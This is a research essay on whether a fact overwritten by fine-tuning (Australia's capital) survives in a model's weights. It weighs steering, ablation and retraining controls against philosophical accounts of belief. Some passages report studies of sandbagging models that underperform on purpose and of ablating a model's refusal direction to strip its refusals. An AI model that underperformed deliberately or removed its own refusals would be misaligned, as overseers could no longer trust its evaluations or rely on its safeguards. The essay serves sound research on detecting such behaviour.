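| Replaced | 3 / 10: Sydney | 3 / 5: Sydney | 11 / 10: Canberra |

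Subtracting 5 from "Sydney" distinguishes the two models, but adding 8 to "Canberra" does not, because it restores the original answer in both.

An intervention that affects only "Sydney" also stops being informative if it is too strong. The suppressed model switches to "Canberra" once the logit of "Sydney" has fallen by more than 3, and the replaced model switches once it has fallen by more than 7. Subtracting 8 leaves the replaced model with logits of 2 for "Sydney" and 3 for "Canberra". If "Melbourne" has a logit of 1, the model answers "Canberra" only because it was the runner-up to "Sydney". A researcher who increases the strength until "Canberra" appears will therefore get that answer from both models.

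### How much a success should count

Bayes' rule gives the weight of a single success:

odds of survival afterwards = odds beforehand × P(restored | survived) / P(restored | replaced)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an intervention restores the original answer in 80% of the models where the fact survived and in 10% of those where a new belief replaced it. (All the rates in this calculation are invented.) The likelihood ratio is then 8. If survival and replacement were equally likely beforehand, restoring the answer raises the probability that the fact survived from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89.

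Now suppose the rates are 95% and 90%. The likelihood ratio is barely above 1, and a success raises the probability only from 0.50 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 0.51. This intervention works more often than the other one, but its success provides almost no evidence.

All four rival explanations raise the rate of restoration in models that have lost the fact. The prior probability that the fact survived also matters. Slocum and colleagues' results give some reason to expect replacement after SDF, at least for plausible claims. If the probability of survival starts at 20%, a successful restoration with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises it to only 67%.

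Researchers can estimate how often restoration succeeds when an answer survives fine-tuning by testing models known to retain the answer, such as the password-locked ones. The success rate when fine-tuning has replaced the answer is harder to estimate because it requires models that lack the fact.

### How much of the answer an intervention can carry

Interventions differ greatly in how much they could contribute to the answer themselves. This ranking starts with those that could contribute most.

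| Intervention | Information it could carry about Canberra |
|---|---|
| Base activations for the same question | Anything up to the finished answer, depending on layer and token |
| A direction trained to produce "Canberra" | The name of the city |
| A direction computed from other facts | Probably not the name, though perhaps a lean towards capital cities |
| A generic direction, such as honesty | Almost none |

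The order of the first two rows could reverse if the base activations come from an early layer. The lean towards capital cities in the third row can also matter, because a direction computed from the true capitals of fifty other countries might favour every word the model associates with being a capital. If that restores "Canberra", the association came from the model, but the model may have worked out the answer from it rather than recalled the original fact.

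The behaviour a direction can produce also depends on how the researcher obtains the direction. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared extracted directions with trained ones on 18 models and nine behaviours, such as answering in French or repeating the last word of the input. They extracted directions in three ways, including the usual difference in average activations. They also trained one vector per layer on examples of the behaviour and added it at every token. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well replies followed the target behaviour, the trained vectors averaged 0.68 and the best of the extracted directions averaged 0.17.

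The trained vectors were so effective partly because they can store answers. Two of the nine behaviours used arbitrary rules, including a table that assigns an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet. The models couldn't have known these rules beforehand, yet the trained vectors averaged 0.83 on the two behaviours. When Gröger and colleagues trained vectors on only 8 of the table's 26 entries, the models answered 28% of new prompts about those entries correctly and 0.1% of prompts about the others. In a test with larger tables, a set of vectors could hold about 200 entries.

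A vector trained to produce "Canberra" could therefore do so whether or not the model remembered the capital. Given the contrast between trained and untrained entries, a better test might be to train a vector on the original capitals of other countries and then ask about Australia. Gröger and colleagues similarly treat an ability as already present if the vector also works on inputs it was not trained on, and as memorised if it works only on its training inputs.

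Random noise contains even less information than a generic direction. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added noise to the weights of models that were underperforming on purpose. These models' scores often rose substantially, while ordinary models' scores hardly changed. The researchers kept the best result from several trials at many noise levels, but they did the same for the ordinary models, so selection alone can't explain the difference. Some of the improvement on multiple-choice tests could be a return to guessing, because a model that avoids the right answer scores below chance. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for the improvement on maths problems, where a model has to produce the answer itself.

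Ordinary training can also disrupt whatever hides an answer. Doshi and Stickland (2024) report in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data almost completely recovered the performance that two unlearning methods had removed. If the data was truly unrelated, the model couldn't have relearned the missing answers from it.

### Eliciting an answer or teaching it

Researchers who fine-tune a model to recover an ability face the same problem as those who steer it. The training may elicit an ability the model already had or teach it a new one. One approach is to limit how much the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands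 of parameters recovered 95% of the gap. So few parameters can't contain a whole ability, which suggests that most of it was already in the model.

This reasoning is much weaker for a single fact. Ye and colleagues cite an estimate that a parameter can store about two bits of knowledge, so two parameters would be enough to pick "Canberra" from 16 cities. But picking the right answers to 1,000 unrelated questions, with 16 options each, takes 4,000 bits. By the same estimate, 100 parameters could store about 200 bits, and no more than 1,600 even if all 16 bits of each parameter were usable. If training 100 parameters restored all 1,000 answers, most of the information must have come from the rest of the model.

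Counting parameters gives only an upper limit on what the training supplied. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of what a model actually learned that helps it with new examples. They point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

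EDL = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_n) − n·L

Here ℓ_i is the surprise of the i-th training answer just before the model trains on it, and L is the average surprise of new answers after training. Surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 1/16 gives a surprise of 4 bits.

For example, a researcher might take a model that has learned false capitals for many countries and retrain it on the true capitals of four of them. If the model still has the true capitals, the four answers might have surprises of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the answers for the remaining countries might average 0.5 bits after training. The EDL is then 6 − 4 × 0.5 = 4 bits, and training has raised the typical probability of the right capital for the other countries from 1/16 to about 0.71. If the model has lost the true capitals, each of the four answers might have a surprise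 of 4 bits, and the answers for the remaining countries might still average 4 bits after training. The EDL is then 16 − 4 × 4 = 0 bits, and the other answers haven't improved.

A large improvement from a few bits is therefore a sign of elicitation. *Bits That Count* tested this on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, and found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching, sometimes just a few bits from one example. The first few examples can teach a model only the format, such as replying with a single city name, which Donoway and colleagues distinguish from learning an ability. These studies concern abilities, so it is unclear how well the measure would work for facts that SDF has contradicted.

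### Controls that would settle more cases

Deeb and Roger used held-out facts as a control, as in the retraining example. They applied unlearning to a set of facts in Llama 3 8B, retrained the model on four fifths of them (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. Since the facts were largely independent, the retraining could undo a general tendency to hide answers but could hardly teach the model the held-out answers.

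On facts from the model's original training, the retrained model was at least 88% as accurate as a model that had the same retraining but no unlearning. This was also true when the unlearning method trained the model on incorrect answers, which is the closest match to the Sydney documents. However, that method used a separate text for each wrong option, so it did not train the model on a single false story. It also lowered accuracy less than the other methods did.

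The 88% figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the comparison model scores 60% on questions with four options, 88% of that is about 53%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the model would have recovered about 28 of the 35 percentage points above chance, or 79%, which is still a strong recovery.

A held-out test on false facts would require a model that had learned many of them. A researcher could compute a direction from forty altered capitals, choose its layer and strength using ten more, and only then ask about Australia. If the model answered "Canberra", the answer probably wouldn't have come from the direction or the choice of settings. The researcher would still need to check that "Canberra" wasn't just the next most likely answer after the false one, which would be easier with facts whose true answer is an unlikely guess. No published study seems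 to have run this test with ablation or steering on SDF models.

We can directly estimate how often an intervention produces the answer by itself by applying it to a model that never learned the fact. Deeb and Roger ran this control with randomly generated birthdays. When they retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, it reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the difference probably comes from selection, since this was the best result they could get.

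The control is harder to build for Canberra because every large language model has been trained on text about Australia. An invented country avoids this problem, but the model then has to learn the original fact through fine-tuning as well. That may affect how much can be restored. In Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment, where the model had learned the facts through fine-tuning, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy for two of the three unlearning methods. They suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove.

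To test how much the search itself contributes, a researcher can repeat the whole procedure with an invented "original" answer, looking for "Ballarat" instead of "Canberra" and choosing the direction and strength again. If the search produces "Ballarat" about as often as "Canberra", restoring "Canberra" is no evidence of memory. Gröger and colleagues' arbitrary tables come closest to this control, because they show that a trained vector can produce answers the model never learned. Nobody seems to have used the control to check a claimed restoration.

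A paired version would be more convincing. The researcher teaches one copy of a model that the capital of an invented country is Elmsworth and another copy that it is Dunmere. The researcher then trains both copies on the same documents naming Port Hale as the capital, and applies the same intervention to both, without using either original name to build it. If one copy now answers "Elmsworth" and the other "Dunmere", the difference must come from their weights. This design follows from Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, which counts information about an answer as gone only if a different answer would have led to the same weights, apart from chance differences in training.

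Paraphrases test whether a success depends on one particular wording. Jiang and colleagues found that their reversal of edits worked much better on reworded prompts than on the original ones, so testing a single wording can overstate or understate the effect. The model also has to answer the same paraphrases without the intervention, because rewording alone can restore an answer. Doshi and Stickland found that simple rewording or a few worked examples in the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold after unlearning. If a reworded question restores "Canberra" without the intervention, the success can't be attributed to the intervention, although the result is itself some evidence that the fact survived.

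If an intervention supplies "Canberra" for one wording, it will probably supply it for all five, so five successful paraphrases aren't independent evidence. If each has a likelihood ratio of 8, the combined ratio may be little more than 8, rather than the 8⁵, or about 33,000 to 1, that multiplying them would give.

### Recovered behaviour without a reversed mechanism

Even if the controls all support survival, the intervention may not have undone what fine-tuning did, and the model may now produce "Canberra" in a different way than it used to. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found a case where a behaviour came back although the change that had removed it was still there.

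They took five chat models and built the ablation of a refusal direction d into the weights:

W' = W − d dᵀ W

This has the same effect as ablating d from the matrix's output each time the model runs. For two of the models, only part of the direction was removed. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. After ordinary fine-tuning on a general set of instructions and answers, it rose to 61%.

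To see whether the fine-tuning had undone the edit, Glass and colleagues computed

reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where E is the change made by the edit, U is the change made by the later fine-tuning, and ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. If U were exactly −E, the reversal would be 1. Suppose the edit changes two weights by (−4, 0) and fine-tuning then changes them by (0.04, 3). The reversal is 0.16/16, or 1%, even though fine-tuning has made a large change, and that change may be enough to bring the behaviour back by another route.

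Across 20 runs, which covered two behaviours and two types of training, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit. It changed the weights almost three times as much along the refusal direction as along random directions, but most of that change didn't restore the old pattern.

The fine-tuning data may have supplied some of the recovered behaviour. About one example in a thousand contained a refusal. In separate runs that used reinforcement learning and a different dataset, the models trained on no written refusals, and their refusal rate stayed at 7%. The two kinds of training differed in several other ways, so the refusals in the data may not fully explain the difference. Still, such a small share of examples seems more likely to have restored an existing ability than to have taught refusal from scratch.

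Glass and colleagues didn't identify the new route. It might reuse parts of the original mechanism or rely on new ones. They also didn't ablate the refusal direction a second time to see whether the recovered refusals still depended on it.

The same could happen with a fact. After an intervention, the Sydney model might answer "Canberra" through a different set of layers while the change that favours "Sydney" remains in place. Rewording the question or training the model a little more might then bring "Sydney" back. To test whether the original mechanism is working again, a researcher could identify the components that the base model uses to recall the capital and disable them in the restored model. If the restored model still answers "Canberra", it is using some other mechanism.

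### Why a failed restoration doesn't prove erasure

The likelihood ratio also determines how much a failure should lower the probability of survival. With success rates of 80% under survival and 10% under replacement, a failure lowers it from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. If a weaker method succeeds in only 20% of models that retain the fact and 2% of those that don't, a failure lowers it only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.98), or 45%. These rates are invented too, but there is good evidence that some common methods often miss what a model can do.

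*The Elicitation Game* tested elicitation techniques on password-locked models, and steering failed to bring out abilities that the researchers knew the models had. In Gröger and colleagues' comparison, the best extracted direction averaged 0.10 on simple operations the models could already perform, such as copying the input, while the trained vectors averaged 0.87. A researcher who tried only extracted directions might have concluded that the models lacked these abilities.

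A method can also fail because fine-tuning hid each fact separately. Deeb and Roger warn that retraining on some facts may then not restore the others. They tried to create such a case by training a model to hide certain invented birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining brought it back to 83%. So their method worked in at least one difficult case, although they couldn't say how well it would work when hiding arises naturally.

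Damage to the model is another possible reason for failure, as with the Harry Potter model that named the wrong author. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that existing unlearning methods tend either to leave knowledge that can return when the model gives more weight to keywords in the prompt, or to disrupt the processing of the whole prompt and cause widespread forgetting.

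There is also a mathematical reason why success and failure aren't symmetrical. In the Elmsworth and Dunmere experiment, suppose the two originals are equally likely, so which one a model learned is 1 bit of information. If the restored answer matches the original 75% of the time and is the other name the rest of the time, it contains about 0.19 bits of information about which one the model learned. The intervention is the same for every model, so that information must come from the weights, which must therefore contain at least 0.19 bits. If the restored answer matches only half the time, it contains no information about the original, but the weights could still contain anything from 0 to 1 bit, since a better method might extract what this one missed.

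A failure to restore an answer is informative when the same method reliably works on facts the researcher knows the model still has. Before testing the Sydney model, a researcher could train another copy of the base model to answer "Sydney" unless the prompt contains a password. If the method restores "Canberra" without the password in 95% of such copies, and in 10% of models that lack the fact, then a failure on the Sydney model lowers the probability that the fact survived from 50% to about 5%. That figure assumes that SDF hides a fact in much the same way as a password lock does, which may well be wrong.

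## When a restored answer counts as a surviving belief

If the controls all support survival, the fine-tuned weights must have contained the information that Canberra is the capital before anybody intervened. This doesn't show that the fine-tuned model believed it, because an object can contain information without believing it, as an atlas does.

A model has stored information about Australia's capital if some method can recover "Canberra" from its weights more often than chance would allow. It has an ability if it can produce the answer itself under some conditions, for instance when it sees a list of four cities. To believe that Canberra is the capital, it also has to rely on the fact when it reasons and acts. O'Neill and colleagues found traces of sentences in models that failed every question about those sentences, so the models had stored information they couldn't use to answer. The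 model that mentioned the usual baking temperature of 350°F but then answered 450°F could produce the fact but didn't rely on it.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *In-Between Believing* (2001), argued that people are sometimes in a state between believing something and not believing it, and that an account of belief based on dispositions might handle such cases. He developed that account in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002).

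Schwitzgebel's main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Somebody who believes this will usually say so when asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, conclude that there is beer in the house and feel surprised if she finds none. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a dispositional stereotype. Believing something means matching its stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief, and neither is saying "Canberra" once. Some of the dispositions are to have conscious experiences, such as surprise. Nobody knows whether language models have any, so we have to rely on what a model says, does and infers.

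A person can depart from the stereotype and still have the belief. If Joe denies having beer because he is stingy, or because a gunman has told him to, Schwitzgebel excuses the departure. Such departures are usually contained, so once the gunman leaves, Joe behaves like any other believer. Schwitzgebel doubts that this gives us a strict rule, but he says our judgment depends on how wide a range of circumstances the departure covers and how much those circumstances matter. If a fine-tuned model gives "Sydney" as the capital only when asked directly, and otherwise relies on Canberra, its departure is contained. If it also relies on Sydney in its travel plans, code and arguments, the departure covers so many circumstances that it is hard to excuse.

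Cases like Geraldine's fall between these two models. Her teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, yet she feels suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. She is confident that he doesn't smoke in some situations and that he does in others, rather than 60% sure in all of them. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions "the case is closed", and there is no further fact about what she really believes. The model that accepted a false law of gravity in some tasks and rejected it in others is a similar case.

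Forgetting also produces in-between cases. Schwitzgebel could once recite his old telephone number, later needed a prompt, and expected that he might eventually only be able to pick it out of a list. A fine-tuned model that picks "Canberra" in a multiple-choice test but never produces it unaided resembles this last stage. On his account, picking the right answer is one of the model's dispositions and isn't evidence of a complete underlying belief.

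### Packing the glass or changing it

Suppression sounds like a case where the belief is present and something stops it from showing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) credits the standard philosophical example, a fragile glass in packing material, to Johnston (1992) and Bird (1998). On the simplest analysis, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. The packed glass wouldn't break, but it still seems fragile, because the packing only interrupts the process that leads from the blow to the break. Johnston calls the packing a masker, and Bird calls it an antidote. *On Dispositional Masks* adds that bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass. Similarly, fine-tuning could suppress a fact about Australia even if nobody ever asks the model about it.

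Changing the glass itself is different. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that dispositions come and go, and that we can cause them to. His example is a glass-blower who anneals a glass, cooling it slowly so that it is less likely to break. Somebody could later reheat the glass and cool it too fast, making it fragile again. That wouldn't show that the annealed glass had been fragile all along, even though it contained all the material needed to make a fragile one.

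Two more of the Encyclopedia's examples resemble interventions that supply an answer. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. In C.B. Martin's example, a device detects when a conductor is about to touch a dead electrical wire and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but until then it is dead. An intervention that switches on only for questions about Australia might work like Martin's device, giving the model a disposition it lacks the rest of the time.

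| Intervention | Closest comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a system prompt that asserts the false fact | Removing packing | The weights stay the same |
| Ablating a direction that blocks "Canberra" | Removing packing, if the block is separate from the belief | Nothing about Canberra goes in, but the computation changes |
| Fine-tuning for honesty on other subjects | Changing the glass, though perhaps only slightly | The weights change, without new facts about Australia |
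| Steering towards "Canberra" | Tearing up the styrofoam dish | The steering produces the answer |

The second row is the hardest to judge, and looking at the network's parts may not help. A network has no boundary as obvious as the one between a glass and its packing. A LoRA in a separate file looks like packing around an intact base model, but a researcher can add the LoRA to the base weights and delete the file. Apart from rounding errors, the merged model gives the same output to every prompt, though it no longer has a separate part to remove. It would be odd if one of these models believed that Canberra is the capital and the other didn't. Ablation raises the same problem, because a researcher can perform it while the model runs or build it into the weights.

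Some philosophers also deny that a lasting part of a thing can mask the thing's own dispositions. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss people who try to follow a rule, such as the rule for addition, but sometimes get it wrong. One proposal is that these people are disposed to follow the rule, but other dispositions mask this one when they make a mistake. Handfield and Bird reject the proposal because some of the interfering dispositions are always fairly permanent and belong to the person. By that standard, nothing that fine-tuning writes into the weights could mask the model's dispositions. Other philosophers accept that a mask can be inside the object.

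The comparison with glass is also weaker here. One reason to call the packed glass fragile is that an exact duplicate outside the packing would be fragile, and many philosophers hold that duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. The base and fine-tuned models have different weights, so they aren't duplicates, and this reasoning doesn't show that the fine-tuned model must share the base model's disposition to answer "Canberra".

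Choi and Gundersen, whose position the Encyclopedia also describes, reject the usual view that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is only disposed to break when struck without its packing. Similarly, we could say that the Sydney model is disposed to answer "Canberra" when asked with the block removed. Both sides could accept that description and still disagree about whether that disposition is enough for belief.

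### Belief as a stored representation

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Against dispositionalism* (2017), reject Schwitzgebel's account. They hold that to believe something is to stand in a particular relation to a mental representation with a somewhat sentence-like structure. Dispositions are effects of the belief rather than the belief itself, so a person can have a belief that has almost no influence on what she says.

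They distinguish failures of storage from failures of access. A man who can no longer recall an acquaintance's name may have lost the representation, or may still have it but be unable to reach it. Access comes in degrees, since a representation may be available to many mental systems or only a few, and under many conditions or only with the right prompt. They think Schwitzgebel's cases seem to have no definite answer partly because he describes them too briefly, and that further tests could show which kind of failure is involved.

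They also think that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street and a nearby railway were parallel, but also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. On this view, Geraldine believes both that her son smokes marijuana and that he doesn't. A fine-tuned model might likewise believe both that Canberra is the capital and that Sydney is. Restoring "Canberra" would then not show whether the model had stopped believing that Sydney is the capital.

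People asked to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts, though the cards are the same. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by the form of the representation, since the second task involves negations. They argue that a dispositionalist can record this difference but can't explain it. Researchers who look for the direction behind a false answer also want an explanation in terms of representations.

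Storage alone isn't enough for belief on their account either. A person can use the same representation to believe, doubt or hope something. The representation counts as a belief only if it has the right role, which includes serving as a premise in inference. A model might store "Canberra is the capital" as a popular misconception, much as the baking model seemed to treat 350°F. An intervention that got such a model to assert the sentence would make it accept a claim it had rejected.

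A restoration would therefore have to show that the representation was in the fine-tuned weights, that it already worked as a belief somewhere in the model, and that the intervention only widened access to it. A researcher could test the second condition without restoring anything, by finding the components that carry the fact in the untouched fine-tuned model, disabling them and looking for changes in other tasks. If the model stopped correcting other people's mistakes about the capital, it had been using the fact for that task. If nothing changed, the model had perhaps stored the fact without using it.

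Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distinguish what people have stored from what they can work out. Other things being equal, someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127. A standard language model passes every token through the same number of layers, so its speed is little help in telling the two apart. A researcher could instead check whether the model needs to write out intermediate steps before it answers "Canberra".

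It is less clear how to apply the rest of their account to models. They define the role of belief by laws from human psychology. One such law is that people feel discomfort when they meet evidence against their beliefs, and try to relieve that discomfort. Nobody has established comparable laws for language models, so we don't know exactly what role a stored fact would need to have to count as a belief.

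### Standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, offer a more practical test, with four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and they leave open whether any language model has one that meets all four. Because the standards apply to internal representations, such as a direction that a truth probe reads, a restored answer is only part of the evidence for a surviving belief.

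Accuracy means that the representation mostly marks true claims as true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. For the Sydney model, we should test this on facts that fine-tuning left alone, such as other capitals. Requiring the right answer about Australia would assume what we are trying to find out. Herrmann and Levinstein add that models trained on specially curated or synthetic data might form beliefs that aren't accurate at all. It may then be better, they suggest, to ask whether a belief is reasonable given the data. "Sydney" might be the reasonable belief for a model trained on 40,000 documents that name it as the capital.

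Coherence requires consistency across rewordings, negations and combinations of claims. If the representation marks "Canberra is the capital" as true, it should mark "Canberra is not the capital" as false. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had probably picked up something other than truth.

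The standard of uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. A probe that works only on Australian cities is little evidence about belief in general. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence that models fall short of this standard, since the direction for truth seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They regard the standard as partly practical, and expect that better methods may find a uniform pattern where simple probes don't.

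To meet the use requirement, the model has to rely on the representation when it produces its output. In one example, a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. A researcher could test the restored model the same way, by pushing its representation of "Canberra is the capital" towards false and checking whether its plans change along with its answer.

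### A trip, an embassy and a challenge

Suppose an ablation makes the Sydney model answer "Canberra". The researcher leaves the ablation on and asks the model to plan a trip to watch a parliamentary debate, which tests use. She then asks where a newly founded country would probably open its embassy in Australia, which tests coherence with the general rule that embassies are in capitals. She asks about a new country rather than France because the model might have memorized where the French embassy is. Finally, she tests stability by telling the model that she is sure the capital is Sydney. Herrmann and Levinstein don't include stability over time among their standards, but they say it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to stay stable within a conversation.

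If the restored model sends the user to Canberra, puts the embassy there and politely disagrees when she says the capital is Sydney, it has most of the pattern we would expect of a believer. If it answers "Canberra" but still plans her trip to Sydney and puts the embassy there, the restoration has brought back little more than a word. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, treats people who sincerely say one thing and are disposed to act on another as in-between cases. Whether we call something a belief can also depend on the context. He describes a child who remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure who the Pilgrims were. If we only care about her score in a quiz on dates, we might say that she believes it. By the same standard, we might say that the restored model believes Canberra is the capital, because it would pass a quiz on capitals.

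A model that gets the trip and the embassy right but changes its answer when challenged is harder to classify. It may give in to confident users on every subject, so the researcher should measure how often the base model gives in about capitals. If the rates are similar, giving in is an excused departure, like Joe's denial at gunpoint.

The ablation can make these tests too easy. If it removes the word "Sydney" everywhere, the model can't write "Sydney" in the travel plan either, so three correct answers may all result from one blocked word. A better test would be a question that can be answered without naming a city, such as whether a visitor to parliament could swim in the sea during the lunch break. Sydney is on the coast and Canberra is inland, so the two beliefs lead to opposite answers.

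### Before and during the intervention

Passing all these tests would show only that the restored model believes the fact while the intervention is on, not that the fine-tuned model believed it without the intervention. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards don't justify inferring the second from the first, because they apply to a model at one time. Herrmann and Levinstein say it is far from clear how stable a model's beliefs should be while training changes its weights.

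The best reason to infer that the model had the belief before its answer was restored is that a belief is connected to many other facts. Suppose a researcher ablates one direction, which she found without using the original answer. The model then says "Canberra", but it also plans a trip to the right city, places the embassy correctly and warns that there is no sea nearby. Removing a single direction could hardly have created all those connections. They were presumably already intact in the weights, and something kept the model from using them, much as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

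However, the untouched model relied on the false claim about Sydney. It planned trips there, drew conclusions from the claim and defended it when challenged. The links to Canberra may have been ready for use, but they did not guide what the model did, as a belief would.

The inference also seems to support conclusions we would reject. Suppose a researcher takes the base model and ablates whatever favours "Canberra". The model might then answer "Sydney", a common mistake that probably appears often in its training data, and might even plan trips accordingly. Nobody would conclude that the base model had believed the capital was Sydney all along, although here too the researcher only removed something and the model then behaved coherently. The truth of "Canberra" doesn't distinguish the cases, since beliefs can be false. The fact that the model answered "Canberra" first doesn't distinguish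 them either, since the glass was also fragile before it was annealed.

The two cases can differ in how each model behaved before the intervention. The base model relied on Canberra throughout, and nothing it did depended on Sydney being the capital. If the fine-tuned model already corrected other people's essays to say "Canberra", the old fact was guiding part of its behaviour, and the intervention extended a belief the model already partly had. A dispositionalist would call the fine-tuned model's earlier state in-between belief, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could call it a belief stored in a fragment with limited access.

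If the fine-tuned model relied on Sydney in every task before the intervention, the inference to a surviving belief is much weaker. A representationalist could still say that the model believed in Canberra but had no access to the belief, but she would need some evidence that the stored fact had the role of a belief while it affected nothing. The restored behaviour can't provide that evidence. The researcher should therefore give the fine-tuned model the same tests before she intervenes. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome will depend on which false claim the model was trained on. The model trained on a false law of gravity had only partly adopted it, so restoring the original answer there could plausibly reveal a belief that was still partly active. The models trained on more plausible false facts mostly kept to them across tasks and when challenged. Restoring the original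 answer in one of those models would be better evidence of stored knowledge than of a belief the model had held all along.
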